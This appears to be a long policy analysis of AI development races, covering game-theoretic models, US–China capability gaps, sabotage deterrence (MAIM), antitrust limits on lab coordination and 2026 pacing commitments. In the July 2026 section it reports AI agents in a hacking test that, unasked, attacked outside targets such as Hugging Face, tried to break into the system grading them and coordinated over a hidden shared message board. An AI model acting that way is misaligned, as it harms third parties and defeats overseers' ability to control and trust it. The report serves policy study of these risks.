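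When everyone knows everyone's capability, the safety level depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under the leader's safety level minus Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e) times the leader's safety level, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety level is Δ/e or less, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. A larger lead therefore allows the leader to take more care, while stronger enmity reduces the care it can take.

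With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

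Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows its own position in the race or its rivals' positions. Teams that know they are close together cut safety sharply, whereas teams without this information all choose the same moderate level of safety. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on other conditions. Public knowledge can be safer if enmity and μ are both low.

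In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the case in their race model where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today outsiders score each new AI model within days, so the case where all teams' capabilities are public is more realistic for released models. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs or governments to monitor each other's progress, because in the race model such knowledge makes unregulated competition more dangerous, yet no agreement could survive without it. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this conflict and warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

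Racing lowers every team's expected payoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a team's average payoff as the expected safety level times [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. For two bitter rivals with public knowledge, at μ = 2, this is about 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both took full care. A windfall clause, which is a company's advance promise to share out extraordinary profits from AI, would lower e in the model because a team that receives part of its rival's winnings has less to fear from losing.

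In this greatly simplified model, the teams choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish cheating, and their capabilities do not change during the race.

### Repeated races and an experiment

Later models let the teams respond to each other. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams race over multiple rounds and divide a market in each round in proportion to their speed. Teams that skip precautions move faster, but others may discover this and stop using their products. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and some take them only as long as their rivals do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same kind of race, with a chance of disaster that rises each time the winner skips a precaution.

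If an unsafe team moves one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, it takes 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the market instead of 50%. A one-in-six chance of being caught and losing its share cancels that gain, because five sixths of 60% is 50%. Moderately good inspection would therefore be enough to remove the market-share advantage of being unsafe. It would not be enough if the team that finishes first also wins a very large prize. A short race makes that prize more important relative to market income along the way, and gives teams that match their rivals' behaviour fewer rounds in which to respond.

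In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this type with pairs of participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The researchers had also planned to compare different levels of risk, but the data did not support the difference they were looking for. Participants' general attitude to risk did not explain their choices either.

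This finding is hard to reconcile with the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team that is far enough behind stops cutting corners because it cannot win. If governments behave like the participants, a large American lead might make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less careful.

The experiment differs from the situation that worries governments, however. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, reports that a safe player earns 1.0 per round against another safe player and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe player and 2.0 against another unsafe one. Two unsafe players therefore earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. An unsafe step is also worth 1.5 units of progress instead of 1, and its only drawback is a growing risk of a setback for the player who takes it. A real loss of control would also harm people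 who had taken every precaution. The same study had leading language models play the game, and they followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers in this kind of research.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

Some leaders might prefer to slow down without waiting for others to do so. Suppose a leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed. Each month, the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes s months, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s months and is gone after L/(1 − s) months.

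| Leader's speed compared with its rival | Lead of 3 months lasts | Lead of 6.5 months lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pause) | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 26 months |
| 0.9 | 30 months | 65 months |

If the leader would otherwise have kept pace with its rival, the long periods at the bottom of the table involve no more total delay than the shorter ones. Whatever speed the leader chose, it is exactly L months behind its original schedule when the lead runs out. A lead of three months allows three months of delay in total, which the leader can take at once or spread over several years.

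The size of the lead depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, counting from when a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score on a general index of capability. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single reading is weak evidence of the trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own general index in the first months of 2026.

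The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag of two slightly older Chinese models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

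These figures compare open-weight models with closed models on public sale, so they measure the gap between the United States and China only indirectly. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. A better Chinese model with private weights would make the national gap smaller than the figures suggest. Unreleased American models would make it larger, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Three to seven months is a reasonable working range for the national gap, provided it is read as an estimate from these indirect comparisons.

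An individual company has less room to slow down than its country. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released publicly on 13 October, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index about six weeks after Anthropic released that model. If a company with a six-week lead slowed to half speed while its rival kept its pace, the rival would catch up in about three months.

The formula also assumes that the rival's speed stays the same, which is doubtful. Followers learn from leaders, partly through distillation, and a rival that has drawn level has nobody left to copy. To pull ahead, it would also need computing power, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China. China might therefore catch up with a slower America and then find it hard to pull ahead. But recursive self-improvement could speed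 up progress so much that a few months' lead becomes a very large difference in capability. Whoever slowed down alone would lose the most ground at that point, which is also when many people would most want a slowdown.

A rival can also be dangerous without catching up to the leader. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

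### Restraint by threat

A state could also try to discourage a rival from racing by threatening to sabotage the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

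Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning in reply to critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that it could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't, so they would prefer to disrupt the project before it succeeded. They could, because frontier training needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, most labs have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. The attacks would escalate from secret interference with training to cyberattacks and finally missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the red line for sabotage at fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

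The prisoner's dilemma payoffs determine how likely sabotage must be to succeed in order to deter racing. Let q be the chance that it succeeds, and v the racer's payoff if it does. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) + vq, which is no better than the 3 from joint restraint when q is at least 2/(5 − v). If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, a 40% chance of success is enough. If it leaves the racer with 1, the same as in a joint race, the chance has to be 50%. If the racer only loses its project and returns to 3, sabotage deters it only when success is certain.

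Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised that last case as an objection. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racer would also have to spend heavily to protect itself, and that its rivals could go on to harsher measures.

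*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, which produced the 2025 draft treaty, explains why harsher measures are a problem. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, which means sabotaging a project so that it fails, from deterrence by punishment, which means attacking other targets and is more likely to escalate. The essay gives reasons to doubt that denial would work. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and they would probably notice and stop an attack on their hardware before it reached most of the chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

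A government might not carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find four of them missing for AI: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain.

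Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation, and a state can disrupt a project without anyone knowing who did it. They are right about attribution, but the victim may still strike back at the country it suspects, so the fear of escalation remains. They also argue that vague red lines can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

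Even if the red line is vague, somebody has to notice when a rival is approaching it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that a government could easily mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. A government watching data centres could also miss an important new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. MIRI adds that AI takes over research gradually, so the line is not crossed on any single day. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from autonomous research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react. If it took weeks, their red line would be too late. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data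 centres.

Even well-informed governments would need labs to keep their security within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the labs. Each act of sabotage would also teach the victim how to prevent the next one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that threats could delay frontier development but not halt it permanently, since better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

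Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone recommends it, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make the temptation less dangerous. But agreeing on warnings and inspections takes much the same cooperation as agreeing on restraint, so the threat of sabotage cannot easily replace an agreement on restraint.

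Other analysts at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. Such preparation could still make restraint easier. If it raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, a party would need to put the chance that the other holds back at only one half, instead of two thirds, to justify holding back itself. The same improvement changes nothing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the formula for w does not include the value of holding back alone.

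## Coordination among the AI companies

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, but agreeing with rivals to slow down may break US competition law. For years the labs avoided both problems by making separate safety promises, few of which depended on what a rival did. In 2026 the heads of the largest American labs began to talk about slowing down together. By early December Anthropic had postponed training a model as a step toward a joint slowdown, but the labs had published no joint commitment on how much to slow down.

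### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each company promised to set a threshold above which risks from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risks below that threshold, and to publish the result before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

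Under that last promise, which looks stricter than anything the labs have offered since, each company set its own threshold, judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, and faced no penalty for ignoring the result. A lab that kept the promise could also fall behind one that broke it. Most of the sixteen companies had published a framework by early 2025, several only days before the summit.

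In September 2026, Altman described another weakness, writing that such frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models and did not cover development, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. The Seoul text did cover development, so if he is right, the companies' frameworks covered less than the companies had promised.

Anthropic's policy now also depends on its competitors. The third version requires the company to delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead over competitors.

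### From June to August 2026

In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about who should act. On 3 June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. It wanted the labs to agree on how to do this in case AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

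*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would do little besides change which lab was ahead.

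Anthropic was behaving like a player in an assurance game, but it stated an expectation rather than a promise. The statement required nothing of the company at the time, because it depended on verification methods that nobody had built yet.

The danger became less theoretical on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its agents had attacked outside targets during a test of how well its models could hack. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company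 discovered this only after the attack.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI paused its training in response. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that similar but less serious incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This matters for coordination because labs that see an accident as another company's blunder have no reason to change their own plans.

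A week after the disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories wrote that they were turning to a government because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

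None of this committed an employer to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. He had signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That is a modest benefit in an assurance game, where people will hold back if others do, because they can find out that others are willing too. But a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do when it is about to overtake a rival.

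### 12 September 2026

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Public attention to the risks rose sharply. The congressional elections were less than two months away, many legislators wanted to be seen doing something, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

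On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted outside evaluators working in every lab, then an agreement among labs in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and finally some coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of three rival labs replied the same day. The times below are from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

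| Time in Washington | Who | What he wrote | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models | To give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need to pace the frontier | To match the commitment on evaluators |
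| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific |

Altman's promise, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, was the only new commitment from a rival. Musk's reply was a surprise because, although he had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2023, he had stayed out of the AI industry's own calls for a slowdown. None of the four said how much slower his company would go, or when it would start. Berkowitz noted that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

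Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI was now preparing a safety case before each training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a documented argument that the risks of a particular step are acceptable. Before the essay appeared, Altman had told Fortune in an interview on 11 September that OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

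Berkowitz gives a less flattering explanation for the timing. Congress was becoming more active, and publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This could be true of some of the four men but not all. Amodei, for instance, had already signed the employees' statement in July. Their motives also don't determine whether a slowdown is a good idea.

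A bigger problem is how little time the plan could gain. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. He also accepts that labs in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is three to seven months, even perfect agreement among American labs would gain less than half of the two years he hopes for. Agreement could still keep competition among them from using up those months.

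### What antitrust law forbids

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification. These include price-fixing and, ordinarily, agreements to limit output. Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause looks very much like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

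How great the legal risk is depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which frontier models undergo tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three ways of arranging this:

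- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement and here there is none.
- Each lab signs a contract with the same outside auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Lawyers could defend this more easily than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
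- The labs sign a formal agreement with each other. A court might treat this as illegal per se.

A pause is more likely to hold if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify, verification and consequences for cheating. However, a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Leaving them out would make a pause safer in court but would give each lab less reason to believe its rivals will stop.

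A safety motive may not protect an agreement among labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by tests, because AI could harm huge numbers of people who never bought anything from a lab. But a lab's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

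A waiver would remove some of the antitrust risk in advance, and it could take several forms. Congress could exempt certain agreements from the Sherman Act, which would give the strongest protection. The Department of Justice could issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, could give an advisory opinion. These letters and opinions reassure companies, but customers and states can still sue.

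Felstead's cleanest solution is a law, rather than a waiver, obliging labs to stop at specified levels of capability. Labs that stopped would then be obeying the law, not conspiring. He also considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

Constantin points out that companies have even less legal certainty in Europe. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit technical development, and since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether an exception applies.

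### Why Altman would not wait

Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. He was right about the measures he listed, because a company can write safety cases or admit evaluators without an agreement with a competitor. Some joint work is probably lawful too. Shared methods for testing models, for example, do not by themselves stop anyone from selling a better product. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves the labs more room for collective safety work than one would think from the debate about a waiver (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

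Altman's argument does not cover a joint limit on the pace of development, the part of Amodei's plan that needed legal help. The two therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman said there was plenty to do without one.

On 15 September, the day after Altman's post, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and an order ending the agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people such an agreement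 might harm.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. It does not claim that the safety worries are fake, and under a per se rule their sincerity would hardly matter.

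The plaintiffs' case is weak because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and companies do not make one merely by praising the same essay. The statements of 12 September contained no rate, threshold or starting date, and two of the four men promised nothing specific. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, but cooperating on safety is not the same as agreeing to improve products more slowly. Even a weak lawsuit can make companies cautious, because a lab that wants to propose a definite rate to its rivals now knows that its statements may be used as evidence.

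US officials were unsympathetic. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors, but stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

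Critics of large technology companies were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some proposals better than others. A licensing system that only rich companies can afford would protect the existing leaders. An agreement among the leaders to slow down would, by itself, give smaller companies time to catch up. Ferguson objected to combining the two. The objection is strongest where the limits would also bind newcomers, but a slowdown that does not bind them would not last long.

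In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court may have ruled out doing so. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not poll a representative sample, but the answers suggest that a business review letter is a more realistic goal than an act of Congress.

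### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI published statements about pacing a few hours apart on 30 November. Anthropic had already postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

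Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing releases reduces a company's sales, but it does not stop the company from using its best model internally.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally for research that makes later models more capable. The wait would slightly slow each step of recursive self-improvement. It is a promise about future models, and Amodei calls it an experiment, which leaves the company room to drop it. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

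All three measures are unilateral, so they need no waiver and no reciprocal action from rivals. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if necessary, and described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders would find it hard to confirm the length of the delay, since only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have begun.

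In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

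The reasoning behind the proposal differs from Amodei's. Altman and Brockman accept that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They add the point of view of humanity as a whole, from which it matters more that people stay in control than who is ahead. A limit on capability would also let a lab move as fast as it likes until it reaches the limit, whereas a delay postpones every later model.

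But a limit of this kind has little force until the labs agree on a number, and OpenAI did not delay its own training when Altman proposed it. The limit also brings back the antitrust problem, because an agreement among competitors on how capable their products may become is close to the formal agreement that Felstead considers most dangerous. Altman might well need an antitrust exemption, or a law, for the limits he proposed in November, though he did not need an exemption for the safety cases he announced in September.

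### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the Anthropic measures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The figure is so low largely because Anthropic has delayed only one large training run, and research and development continue in the meantime. Researchers can keep improving training methods in December, and the run that starts in January can benefit from what they find. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the effect is slightly too low.

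Waiting periods do more, because they recur with every new model and interrupt the process by which one model helps to build the next. The forecasters estimated how much later two milestones would arrive:

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
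| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from wide ranges, and the assumptions are generous. The first row assumes that a lab observes the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The second row assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make many small improvements without waiting.

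Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's next model will be at least six weeks late, and the company could lose customers and its position as a leading developer, but the date when somebody's AI becomes dangerous will hardly change. Giving the whole world more time was not Anthropic's main stated aim. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it barely slows AI progress.

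Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is necessary. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. A six-week delay will not settle the disagreement, because it depends on how hard alignment is.

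### Whether the labs mean it

On the day of the September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks, like others, also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

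Anthropic at least partly met the first challenge eleven weeks later. But Sacks's two arguments conflict, because the more a lab slows down alone, the better it proves its sincerity and the more of its lead it gives up. A lab cannot satisfy both demands, so failing one of them is weak evidence of bad faith.

Money is a more serious reason for doubt. In principle any lab could slow down, but the labs have made much of their progress by competing to build more powerful models, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out. Landymore makes the same point with some sarcasm about Altman, who runs one of the world's largest labs and worries that AI is moving too fast.

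OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, while Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount ever raised in an initial public offering. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days later. New shareholders will usually want revenue to grow, and a lab that keeps its best models off the market, or trains them later than it could, is asking them to accept less revenue for reasons they may not share. But a company that has just raised $81 billion can absorb a six-week delay more easily than one that is short of cash.

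Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. He also believes that competition can make labs safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

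Companies can coordinate without an agreement, and so without much legal risk, by matching one another's commitments. Altman's quick promise to match the commitment on evaluators suggests this can work. But it was an easy test, because a commitment on evaluators is easier to match than one to delay a major training run.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other labs but also speeds up the whole field. Its rivals then race towards both safer practices and superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed. He grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

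In an October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific review commissioned at the Bletchley summit, urged safety-minded employees to quit. If many did, the labs would lose people like those who signed the July statement, and the race to the top would lose the recruits who are supposed to drive it. How great a loss that would be depends on how much influence such employees have inside the labs. They have helped persuade their employers to talk about slowing down, but the labs have not yet agreed on a pace.

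## The US government's voluntary accord and the bills in Congress

American labs have not agreed on a pace for AI development, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to try. Congress could solve both problems by setting a pace itself. President Trump prefers voluntary promises, and on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of such promises. None of the stricter federal proposals had become law by early December.

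### What the companies signed

The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has a copy. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model.

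The signatories write in the opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord is therefore mostly six parallel promises. No company's duties depend on what the others do, which avoids most of the antitrust problem but does little for a lab that would slow down if its rivals did. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, but agreeing on how to test models would not commit them to a pace of development.

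The rest of the text sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes one by one:

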